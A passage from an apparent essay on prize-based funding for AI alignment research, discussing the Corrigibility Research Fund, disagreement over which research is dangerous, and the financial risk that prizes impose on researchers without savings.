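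This could easily happen in alignment, where people disagree about which research is dangerous. One commenter on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* argued that publicly solving corrigibility would greatly increase the risk of astronomical suffering, because it could put obedient superhuman AI in the hands of a few people. Harms disagreed, but said he might reward a good argument that such research is harmful. Buyers could refuse to pay for any project that looked too risky at the start, however well it went, which would give investors a reason to avoid it. But buyers would then have to assess the original plan, and they could all share the same blind spot about danger.

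Researchers also need to pay their rent while they work. Someone who gives up $10,000 in wages for a 20% chance of a $60,000 prize comes out ahead on average, but gets nothing four times out of five. People with savings or a salary can take that risk more easily, so prizes may favour people the field already employs. More than 100 people applied for the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round of ordinary grants, asking for about $2.5 million, and eight received a total of $132,000. Harms hopes that researchers will start on a grant and win prizes once their work has proved valuable. He would also welcome investors who pay researchers up front for a share of any prize, but they would have to predict what he will like.
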